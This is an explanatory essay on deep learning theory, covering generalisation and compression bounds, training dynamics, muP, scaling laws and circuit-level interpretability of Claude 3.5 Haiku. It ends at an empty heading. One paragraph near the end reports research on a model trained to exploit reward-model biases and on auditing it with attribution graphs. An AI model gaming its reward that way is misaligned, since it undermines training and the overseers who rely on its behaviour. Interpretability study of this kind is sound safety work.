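The counting argument divided the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among all the classifiers, but an unequal division works too. Give each classifier h the share δP(h), where the numbers P(h) add up to at most 1 and do not depend on the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

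If P, the prior, gives every classifier the same probability, the formula reduces to the textbook bound, as Mingard and colleagues (2023) note in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. The prior need not reflect what anyone believes, because a poor choice loosens the bound without making it false.

A popular choice assigns a prior of about 2^(−C) to a classifier that takes C bits to describe. The limit on the gap then no longer depends on the size of the class. If a network's million trained weights compress to 10,000 bits under a code fixed in advance, the limit is again about 0.26. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) describes the procedure as training a model with any optimiser, measuring its training error and stored file size, and putting both numbers into the formula.

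This kind of bound can distinguish Zhang and colleagues' two runs. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them from the images has to store nearly all of them. The formula then gives a limit of about 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be. A network trained on real labels may be much more compressible.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend the idea to a random choice among many networks. The penalty depends on how far the distribution of chosen networks departs from the prior. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, the penalty shrinks because no single setting has to be specified exactly. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy searched for the distribution that minimised such a bound and obtained a value below 1 for networks trained on MNIST. The bound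 became vacuous when the labels were random.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou and colleagues (2018) obtained bounds for practical image classifiers by compressing them, though they called these bounds "far from tight". They estimated that a sharp bound would need a network compressed to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size they had achieved. Wilson reports that by 2022 a better compression method gave an upper bound of 16.6%, with 95% confidence, on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights. This bound is close enough to the network's real performance to be informative.

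Most of these guarantees apply to a compressed, randomised or retrained network, which may not be the one whose success needed explaining. In the linear example above, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier whose error is easy to bound, but this does not explain why the original works. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that compression succeeds by removing this kind of irregularity. Wilson answers that compressed image classifiers often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that how easily a network can be compressed is itself informative.

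Researchers have since tried to remove the need for such changes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) derives bounds for trained networks as they are. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) uses differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example can affect the result much. A privately trained network reveals little about its data, so it can serve as the centre of a prior. The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for large networks on MNIST with their ordinary weights. Two other papers from 2026 avoid working directly with the weights. *Bound to Disagree* derives its bounds from a substitute model that is easier to certify, and *Escaping Parameter Space* uses the quality of the network's internal representations.

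### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the number of bits needed to encode the token that actually comes next. The formula is difficult to apply here because the tokens in a text are not independent, and because the loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the actual token a probability near zero.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the first difficulty by treating whole documents as the independent examples. For the second, they mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which caps the loss. They also made GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, highly compressible by training only a short list of numbers. This list, combined with fixed random matrices, determined all the changes to the weights,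 so only the list had to be stored.

They proved that this model would need at most 12.12 bits per token on new documents, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. Its most probable next token would be wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for guessing. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for such models, but they are weak, and the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. It needed 10.53 bits per token on held-out text, while the same architecture trained normally needed 4.35. The bound for the normally trained model was 70.76 bits per token, far worse than guessing.

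The team then treated each token as a data point (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*). They used the mathematics of martingales, which can handle sequences whose items depend on earlier ones. Counting tokens gave them many more data points, so the bounds could cover much larger models. At 2 bits per weight, the 70 billion weights of LLaMA2-70B take up about 140 billion bits, while the data set used for the bound has 1.2 trillion tokens. Rounding the weights after training was enough to obtain a non-vacuous bound for a model that writes good text.

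In exchange, the guarantee became narrower. It limits the average loss if the next token were drawn afresh for each context in the training text, but does not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it still requires generalisation, because many different words can follow most contexts. They found that an estimate of this loss closely tracked the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks.

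Larger models can also have better bounds. In the 2023 experiments, going from 124 million to 849 million weights lowered the limit only from 12.12 to 12.01 bits, and the limit on errors did not improve steadily. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues studied the effect of scale more systematically in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). When developers divide a computing budget most efficiently, a model has about one weight for every 20 training tokens, whatever its size. If every weight stored the same amount of information, a simple compression bound would stay about the same as models grew. But larger models store less information per weight, and their loss varies less from token to token. With a bound that uses this smaller variation, the guaranteed gap shrinks with scale. The theorem is proved, but the two trends that make the gap shrink were found by measurement,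 and nobody has derived them from the training process.

### Wilson's case that the puzzle is smaller than it looks

Wilson argues that people found deep networks mysterious because they expected learners to avoid overfitting by excluding complicated functions. A learner can instead allow every function and prefer the simpler ones among those that fit, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His example is a polynomial with terms up to x^150 and a penalty that rises with the power of x. If the data lie on a line, the polynomial becomes that line, because it fits them with the lowest penalty. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses the higher powers and fits them perfectly. So a model much simpler than a deep network does what surprised people in the random-label experiment.

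He also reports that Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, reproduce the experiment's results on partly corrupted labels. In his view, compression and PAC-Bayes bounds explain this behaviour because they depend on the function the learner chose rather than on all the functions it could have chosen. He concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. He leaves other questions open, including why larger networks are easier to compress and how networks learn useful internal representations.

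Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that Wilson's account applies "simple" to single functions, whereas the classical theory is about small classes of functions. A small class guarantees a small gap whether or not the world is simple, even if every function in the class is complicated. Whether a single function is simple depends on the language used to describe it, and favouring simple functions helps only if they suit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that compression bounds are valid, but note that these are tight only when compressible functions fit the data. They argue that calling the preference for simple functions Occam's razor can hide a substantial assumption. They cite evidence that the bias of standard ReLU networks towards simple functions suits images well but some tabular data poorly.

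Wilson partly answers the point about language. Switching programming languages lengthens a description by at most the length of a translator, usually a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside a large data set. But with a small data set of 50,000 examples, adding a 5-kilobyte translator to a 10,000-bit description raises the limit from 0.26 to 0.59.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. If a trained network compresses well, the bound shows that it will generalise to data from the same source, with no assumption that the world is simple. Wilson is right that this resolves the paradox of the random labels. But compressibility is measured after training, and the bound doesn't explain why training on photographs or text produces compressible networks. That would require an account of the data and the training, so Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that a gap remains.

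### What a bound explains

Jesse Hoogland goes further in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (2023), arguing that bounds serve mainly as "political benchmarks" and offer little theoretical insight. He puts more hope in singular learning theory, which studies the structure of individual models. His complaint fits the vacuous bounds well but is too harsh on compression bounds, which explain why counting weights was a mistake and correctly give no guarantee for a network that has memorised noise.

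A good bound explains a model's success by showing that, given the amount of data, the training error and the model's short description, a large error on new cases was very unlikely. This explanation holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the training data and success is measured in the same way. A bound on a model's loss in predicting text therefore doesn't show whether it can solve equations. Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* makes the related point that training large models is like teaching a student skills that transfer to other problems, and that a purely statistical account tends to miss this transfer.

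Even within those conditions, the bound does not identify which function the network learned or how the network computes it. Two networks that make the same number of training errors and compress to the same size receive the same guarantee, even if one recognises dogs by their fur and the other by the grass behind them.

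## Predicting how training will go

Compression bounds apply only once training is over. To predict the outcome beforehand, theorists have to solve equations for how the weights change from step to step. Nobody can solve these equations for a network of realistic size, but theorists have solved them for simplified networks and for networks so wide that the behaviour of individual units averages out.

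### Why learning comes in stages

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, removed the bends from the network. With two layers of weights and no ReLU, it computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x and ŷ are lists of numbers and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Such a network can represent only linear functions, but training it is still a nonlinear problem, because the two sets of weights multiply each other, as w₁ and w₂ do in the four-weight network.

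Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous. They then use the singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, to split the task into components. Each component links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the data connect the two. In a collection of photographs, a strong component might separate animals from vehicles and a weaker one cats from dogs.

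For suitable starting weights, the components don't interfere with each other. Let a be the weight from a component's input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to its output pattern. The network then has the component at strength u = ab, and learning is complete when u reaches s. The loss is ½(s − ab)², and gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. If a and b start equal they stay equal, so a² and b² are both u. By the product rule,

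τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

The factor s − u slows learning near the end. The factor u slows it at the beginning, because a component that is almost absent from the network grows very slowly. Integrating the equation gives the time needed to get from u₀ to u₁:

t = (τ/2s) ln[ u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁)) ]

Suppose two components both start at 0.01. The one with strength 3 is half learned at about 0.95τ, and the one with strength 1 at about 2.30τ. When the strong component is 90% learned, at 1.32τ, the weak one is only 12% learned. The loss therefore drops, levels off and drops again. In a network with a single layer of weights, the equation would be τ du/dt = s − u, and both components would be half learned at about 0.7τ. The stages are therefore a result of depth.

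Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features that had a tree-like structure. The formula approximated linear networks that started from small random weights reasonably well, even though those weights did not meet its assumption about the starting weights. It also roughly matched a nonlinear network, but Saxe and colleagues expected this to depend on the task. A nonlinear network is often almost linear while its weights are small, and the researchers did not expect the formula to stay accurate once the network became strongly nonlinear.

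The theory also predicted that, if the components start out separated, the best learning rate should fall in proportion to 1/depth and the number of training steps should level off as layers are added. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with between 3 and 100 layers on the MNIST digits and found both effects. With standard random starting weights, deeper networks took longer to train. Starting with random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every signal that passes through them, removed the delay. Linear networks are too simple to be useful classifiers, but studying them led to practical advice on how to start training.

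Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. Some theorists think this helps generalisation, because the strong components tend to be signal and the weak ones noise. According to *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks also reproduce several features of how children acquire concepts.

### Lazy training

Another way to make the equations solvable is to keep the bends and treat the network as linear in its weights. For a small enough step, the change in the output at x = 1 is the learning rate times the error times a number K. To find K, take the rate at which the output changes with each weight, square these rates and add them up. At the start, the four-weight network has

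K = (−2)² + (−2)² + 1.5² + 1² = 11.25

This predicts that one step will move the output from −2 to −2 + 0.05 × 2 × 11.25 = −0.875. The true value is −0.935, because K changes during the step, from 11.25 to about 9.06. If K had stayed at 11.25, every step would multiply the error by 0.4375, and we could calculate the whole of training in advance, as with the parabola.

With more than one example, K becomes a function of two inputs, K(x, x′), which describes how much a training step on x′ moves the output at x. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) named this function the neural tangent kernel and proved that, as every hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a limit that does not change during training. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Large Depth Limit* (2019) reports that, for ordinary layered networks, this limit depends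 only on the number of layers.

Training such a network amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of features. Theorists can calculate which function it will learn and, if they know the structure of the data, its average error on new examples. But the hidden units' responses to any given input barely change during training, so the network never learns features that suit its data. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

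### How the output scale decides

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that lazy training depends on the scale of the output and can happen in networks of any width. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of m units, and its output is the sum of the units' contributions multiplied by a constant. Training has to change the output by about 1. If it moves every unit by d in a helpful direction, the sum changes by about md.

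- If the constant is 1/√m, the output changes by √m × d, so d only has to be about 1/√m. With 10,000 units, each one moves by about 0.01.
- If the constant is 1/m, the output changes by d, so each unit has to move by about 1 however many there are.

Under the first scaling, a wide network can fit its data while its units hardly change, which theorists call lazy training. The second is called mean-field scaling because theorists can track the distribution of the units instead of each one. Under this scaling, the network's output starts close to zero and its features change during training, which theorists call the rich regime.

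The argument extends to any smooth model. Training is approximately linear when the quantity

(error × curvature) / slope²

is small, where slope and curvature describe how the output depends on the weights. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared slope by α². As long as the error at the start stays about the same, the whole quantity shrinks in proportion to 1/α. A large enough α therefore makes training lazy.

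Simon and colleagues repeated one of Chizat's experiments, in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. With α at 0.1, the 200 units grew and clustered around the directions of the other network's three units. With α at 30, they hardly moved, even though the loss fell.

Chizat and colleagues also tested whether practical image classifiers might work in the lazy regime. They trained widened versions of two standard networks on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with α set to ten million.

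| Network | Normal training: test accuracy | Lazy training: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, widened | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, widened | 91.0% | 56.7% |

Older linear methods with hand-designed or random features reached 82% to 84%, so the lazy networks did worse than methods that learn no features. Part of the gap arose because gradient descent had trouble solving the lazy networks' linear equations, so they got only 55% to 61% of their training images right. A linearised network that another team designed to avoid this problem reached 77.4%, still well below normal training. The lazy theory is correct about the networks it describes, but these don't include successful image classifiers. It may better describe fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished language model to a task, which Simon and colleagues say seems nearly linear.

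### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

The theory of the rich regime has had one widely cited practical result, which concerns how developers choose hyperparameters. These are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate and the size of the starting weights. Developers can try hundreds of combinations on a small model but not on one that costs millions of dollars to train, and the best settings for a small model are often bad for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) showed this mismatch in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Widening its hidden layers from 256 to 8,192 units shifted the best learning rate by about a factor of ten.

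They explain the problem with a linear network that has one input, n hidden units and one output. Its output is the sum of the products VᵢUᵢ, times x. In a standard set-up, each input weight Uᵢ starts at a random value of about 1 and each output weight Vᵢ at about 1/√n. The products have random signs and largely cancel, so the output starts at about the same size for any n. A step of gradient descent with learning rate 1 adds θUᵢ to Vᵢ and θVᵢ to Uᵢ, where θ depends on the error and the input. The sum becomes

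ΣVᵢUᵢ + θΣUᵢ² + θΣVᵢ² + θ²ΣUᵢVᵢ

The second term comes from the change in the output weights and is about nθ, because it sums n squares that are each about 1. It is 16 times larger in a network with 4,096 hidden units than in one with 256. The third term comes from the change in the input weights and is only about θ. Dividing the learning rate by n would reduce the second term to θ, but it would also reduce the third to θ/n, so the input weights of a wide network would hardly learn.

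One learning rate cannot suit both layers, so the output weights start at about 1/n and get a learning rate proportional to 1/n, while the input weights get one proportional to n. Both terms are then about θ at any width. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, extends these rules to every layer of a deep network, so that each layer learns as fast as it can without making the output blow up. Yang and Edward Hu derived it in 2021 by working out which scalings keep training stable and useful at infinite width. Every such scaling led to either lazy or rich behaviour, and only μP lets all the layers learn features.

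With μP, the best learning rate hardly changed as the CIFAR-10 network became wider. Developers can therefore tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. They tuned a model with 40 million weights, made by reducing the width from 4,096 to 256, and trained it 467 times with random settings. Of these runs, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion, while the large model would train on 300 billion. The cost of training is roughly the number of weights times the number of tokens, so tuning cost

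0.04 × (350 × 4 + 117 × 16) / (6.7 × 300) ≈ 0.07

or about 7% of the cost of training the large model once. The table compares the result with a new run of the same size that used GPT-3's original settings, and with the published GPT-3 model of nearly twice the size. LAMBADA asks a model for the last word of a passage and HellaSwag for the most plausible continuation of a text.

| Test | 6.7 billion weights, settings from the small model | 6.7 billion, original settings | 13 billion, published |
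|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.98 | 2.03 | not given |
| LAMBADA, no examples in the prompt | 73.5% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several examples in the prompt | 74.7% | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| HellaSwag, no examples in the prompt | 72.0% | 66.7% | 70.9% |

Yang and colleagues disclose two flaws in the comparison. The new run with the original settings mistakenly represented word positions differently. The model with the transferred settings also kept diverging until the team switched to more precise arithmetic, and they lacked the resources to repeat the other run with it. Some of the improvement may therefore not come from μP.

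A smaller experiment on translating German into English gives a cleaner comparison between tuning the full model directly and tuning a model a quarter as wide, then transferring the settings. The team gave both methods the same computing budget and repeated each search 25 times. The median score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, was 35.33 for transfer and 35.00 for direct tuning. The main benefit of transfer was reliability, since a quarter of the direct searches scored 33.62 or less, while a quarter of the transfer searches scored 35.27 or less. When the team copied settings without μP, training diverged.

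The theory does not cover everything developers need to set. Regularisation settings, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer well because the right amount depends on how much data there is. Transfer to deeper models worked in some designs, but the 2022 theory justified transfer only to wider ones.

The theory also doesn't fully explain why transferring settings from a small model to a large one is useful. If the small model were already close to the infinite-width limit, it would perform about as well as the large one, so there would be no need to train the large one. In practice, the best settings stop changing at widths where the loss is still improving. Yang and colleagues left this as a puzzle. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few aggregate properties of the network stabilize at small widths and largely determine the best settings.

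Jamie Simon compares the method to testing a scale model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineers know how the strength of materials changes with size. He told Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, in an interview that developers used the method a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it now shapes how people think about scaling up models.

### Laws that came before their explanations

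Other regularities in training came from measurement, and the best known are scaling laws. Within a family of architectures, the final loss falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of weights or the amount of computation, provided the other two are not limiting performance. Each tenfold increase therefore reduces the loss by the same proportion. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, and a hundred times as much by 0.63.

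The deep linear network shows how such a law could arise. Suppose a task has many components, with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the network starts with a tiny value for each. The time it takes to learn a component is roughly inversely proportional to the component's strength, so a network trained ten times as long learns about ten times as many components. After it learns the first k, the remaining loss is half the sum of the squares of the other strengths, or about 1/(2k). Ten times as much training therefore leaves about a tenth of the loss. If the strengths fell more slowly, as 1/k^0.75, ten times as much training would leave about a fifth. In this model, the exponent of the law depends only on the data.

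Nobody knows what corresponds to these strengths in real networks. Some theorists attribute the exponent to a power law in the structure of the task, as in this example, and others to the number of dimensions along which the data vary or to the way networks pack many features into few units. The architecture and the training algorithm may matter too. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings, though they see progress in a 2026 paper by Cagnetta and colleagues. Developers can extrapolate a curve they have already measured, but they cannot calculate the curve for a new kind of data.

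Theorists have got further with a law about the learning rate. For the parabola 3w² − 4w + 5, gradient descent converges only if the learning rate η is below 1/3. This is because the parabola's curvature, the rate at which its slope changes, is 6, and the curvature must be below 2/η. A deep network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and theorists call the largest one the sharpness. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained networks on the full data set at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would level off near 200.

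On a parabola, training at a sharpness above 2/η would diverge. In a deep network, the weights instead begin to oscillate along the steep direction, which pushes them towards flatter regions and reduces the sharpness. Theorists have derived this effect from how the curvature varies. By 2025 Cohen and colleagues could describe training as a smooth path plus these oscillations, and their predictions closely matched experiments on realistic networks. They have yet to explain why the sharpness rises, except in simple cases such as deep linear networks.

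### Predicting what an image generator will draw

Theorists have also predicted individual outputs. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. It learns to do this from training images with noise added. If it learned to remove noise from those images perfectly, it could only reproduce them. Actual diffusion models produce new images, so their creativity must come from their departures from the perfect solution.

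These departures are surprisingly regular. When researchers gave the same noise to several diffusion models with different architectures, the models generated nearly identical images. That suggests the result depends on something the architectures share. One candidate is locality, the tendency to work out each part of an image mainly from what surrounds it. A network that works locally can combine patches that fit different training images. According to Simon and colleagues, theories based on locality and an ability to adapt to geometric structure make accurate quantitative predictions about what diffusion models do. They cite 2025 work by Mason Kamb (one of their co-authors) and Surya Ganguli.

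This prediction goes beyond forecasting a loss because it concerns the content of the images. It depends on a property that is easy to state for images, but nobody has found an equally simple assumption that predicts the sentences a language model will write.

### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues take results like these as signs that learning mechanics is emerging. They describe five lines of evidence and acknowledge how much each leaves unexplained.

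| Line of evidence | Examples | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that can be solved exactly | Deep linear networks, linearised networks | A general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its data and its weights |
| Limits that simplify the problem | Infinite width, with lazy or rich training | Proof that real networks are approximations to infinite ones |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, the levelling off of sharpness at 2/η | A derivation of the scaling exponents |
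| Theories of hyperparameters | μP | An explanation of why some training algorithms work better than others |
| Behaviour shared by very different systems | Different diffusion models that draw the same images | An agreed way to measure how similar two networks are inside |

Much of the second line relies on the Discretization Hypothesis, which is Simon and colleagues' name for the belief that a finite network is a rough version of an infinite one, much as a weather model with a coarse grid is a rough version of the continuous atmosphere. Finite size would then reduce accuracy, and its only benefit would be to save money. Finding an advantage of finite size that could not be obtained in any other way would disprove the hypothesis.

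The fifth line is the least settled. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models, which suggests that both kinds of model are learning the same structure in the world. But a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues found that this convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

Simon and colleagues do not expect a complete theory of large language models soon. They hope for "local theories" of parts of the process, such as how to set the learning rate, which can be useful without explaining the whole model. They argue that the field needs both this kind of theory and a theory of data, which some people say it needs instead.

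### What a sceptical reviewer conceded

In *Quick Paper Review*, posted on the AI safety site Alignment Forum in April 2026, LawrenceC thinks the case that there will be some theory is stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful. He argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained things people already knew. He accepts μP as an exception, but points out that researchers could have found it by experiment or with a toy model. Engineers had told him that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with large language models.

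His account of what engineers find useful conflicts with Simon's, and both are based on conversations. Yang and colleagues' published experiments show that μP can save a lot of tuning. The linear network with one input is enough to derive the basic rules, but that toy model is itself theory. A developer who relied on trial and error would have had to discover a separate rule for each kind of layer.

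LawrenceC also objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. Simon and colleagues would largely agree, since they say that such a theory is too low-level to deal with meaning on its own. For example, the formula for a deep linear network predicts when a component will be learned, but someone has to look at the data to find out that the component separates cats from dogs.

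In the discussion below the review, a commenter argued that if such sophisticated theory explains so little about the best language models, the complexity that matters is probably in the data. LawrenceC replied that data cannot be the whole explanation, because a rock does not generalise however much data it receives. The experiments on lazy training support his reply, since the same architecture trained on the same photographs reached 90% or 60% accuracy depending on the scale of the output.

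A few days later, LawrenceC wrote that he had been a bit too harsh. He had thought of μP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but further reading showed him that it drew on two earlier lines of mean-field work, one on how wide two-layer networks train and the other on how signals travel through deep networks before training starts. He now accepted that at least one tradition in deep learning theory had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that were later confirmed in practice. He still thought theorists were far from explaining why trained networks generalise, why particular architectures work and which features a network will learn.

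## Reading the algorithm out of a trained network

No theory yet predicts which features a network will learn, so researchers have to search for them in the trained network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) cites Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse engineering a compiled program whose source code is missing.

Most of this work now concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for every token in a text and updates the lists layer by layer. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. MLP layers, which are blocks of simple units like the hidden unit in the four-weight network, process each list separately. The model then predicts the next token from the last token's list.

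### From a behaviour to a circuit

The researcher starts with a behaviour narrow enough to test. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The output alone doesn't show whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised the answer from similar sentences.

The next step is to look for features that might be involved, such as one for Texas. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Researchers record activations on texts about Texas and texts about other things, then fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. A probe can find only features that researchers thought to look for, and even a perfectly accurate one doesn't show that the model uses the information.

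Inspecting units one at a time rarely works, because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose two units represent three concepts, and training gives the concepts directions 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, at strength 1, a measurement along its own direction gives 1 and along each of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. If two are present at strength 1, the measurement along each of their directions drops to 0.5. So the scheme works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described superposition as the challenge his team was trying to resolve first.

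Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition without anyone naming the concepts in advance. In the simplest version, a small network turns the activations a into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild a from it:

f = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Df + c

Training adjusts the tables E and D and the lists b and c to minimise

|a − â|² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second keeps most entries of f at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each column of D is the direction for one entry of f. Researchers read the texts that make an entry large and label the entry accordingly, for example as "Texas".

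Probes and autoencoders only observe the model, so researchers have to intervene to find out which parts affect its output. Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. Activation patching copies a part's activation from one run into another. Suppose the score for "Austin" is 4 higher than the score for "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt, and 4 lower when Oakland replaces Dallas. If copying one part's activation from the Oakland run into the Dallas run reduces the difference from 4 to 1, that part alone has moved the difference three eighths of the way to its Oakland value.

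The researcher then tests the connections between the important parts in the same way, assembles them into a circuit and states the algorithm it carries out. That algorithm should predict the effect of an untried intervention. Even if the prediction succeeds, more than one circuit may fit the result, so control experiments matter.

### Induction heads

The best-known circuit in language models continues repeated phrases. Take the text "Ada Byron wrote notes. Ada" and treat each word and the full stop as one token. A model that has never come across Ada Byron can still predict "Byron" in three steps:

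1. At "Byron", a head in an early layer gives most of its weight to the token just before and copies its identity. The list for "Byron" now also records that the previous token was "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer, the induction head, compares the current token with these records. The comparison produces a high score at "Byron", because the record there matches.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Byron" into the list for the second "Ada", which raises the probability that "Byron" comes next.

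A head converts its scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the score is 5 at "Byron" and 0 at the other five positions, "Byron" gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 5), or 97% of the weight.

The algorithm is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If the network uses this algorithm, changing the first "Byron" to "Lovelace" should change the output to "Lovelace". The circuit should also work on strings of random tokens, which no model could have memorised. Disabling the early head should stop the induction head from finding the match, even though the induction head itself is unchanged. A transformer with a single layer of attention cannot use this algorithm, because the second step needs the result of the first.

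Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described these heads in 2021. They also showed how to tell from the weights alone whether a head copies tokens. They multiplied together the tables of weights that turn a token into a list of numbers, pass that list through the head, and convert the result into scores for the next token. If each token mainly raises its own score, the head copies. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads later led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer.

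### What the procedure assumes

Induction heads suit the procedure unusually well, because they largely satisfy four assumptions behind it:

- Features are directions. The network represents a concept by moving its activations along a particular direction, and the distance shows how strongly the concept is present.
- Behaviour is local. A small part of the network produces it, so researchers can hold the rest at average values without losing it.
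- Activity is sparse. Only a few features are active on any one input, and only a few connections between them matter.
- The parts are compositional. What the circuit does follows from what each part does and how they are connected.

Any of these can fail. If every feature depended on thousands of others, the diagram would be accurate but unusable. Ablation can mislead when other heads compensate for the one researchers removed, which is called self-repair. A feature's role may also depend on context. One of the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with its role in the Dallas prompt.

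### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their main obstacle was the MLP layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that a feature found by a sparse autoencoder typically combines a great many nonlinear units, so a circuit traced through them becomes too large to analyze. They proposed using a transcoder instead, which is a wider layer trained to reproduce what an MLP layer does to its input with only a few units active at a time.

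*Circuit Tracing* introduces Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with 30 million features and replaced the model's MLP layers with it. For each prompt, they added error terms for whatever this replacement model failed to reproduce, and fixed the attention patterns to those of the original model. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a constant. The result is an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the links are these effects. The researchers removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

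In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". There was also a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the "capital" features barely changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, it answered "Sacramento".

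They also found evidence of planning. The model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different second line that ended in "habit". They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder missed some of them.

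Another case, closer to a safety audit, involved a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. In 50 sampled responses to a question about law schools, the model added advice to call the emergency services in 42% of them and urged the user to vote in 56% of them. Suppressing the features linked to these biases cut the rates to 6% and 0%. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important reasoning in a real audit, so finding no problem would be only weak evidence of safety.

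"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, which is a serious omission. The most important step in an induction head is finding the right earlier token, and an attribution graph would assume that step instead of explaining it.

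### Google DeepMind's negative results

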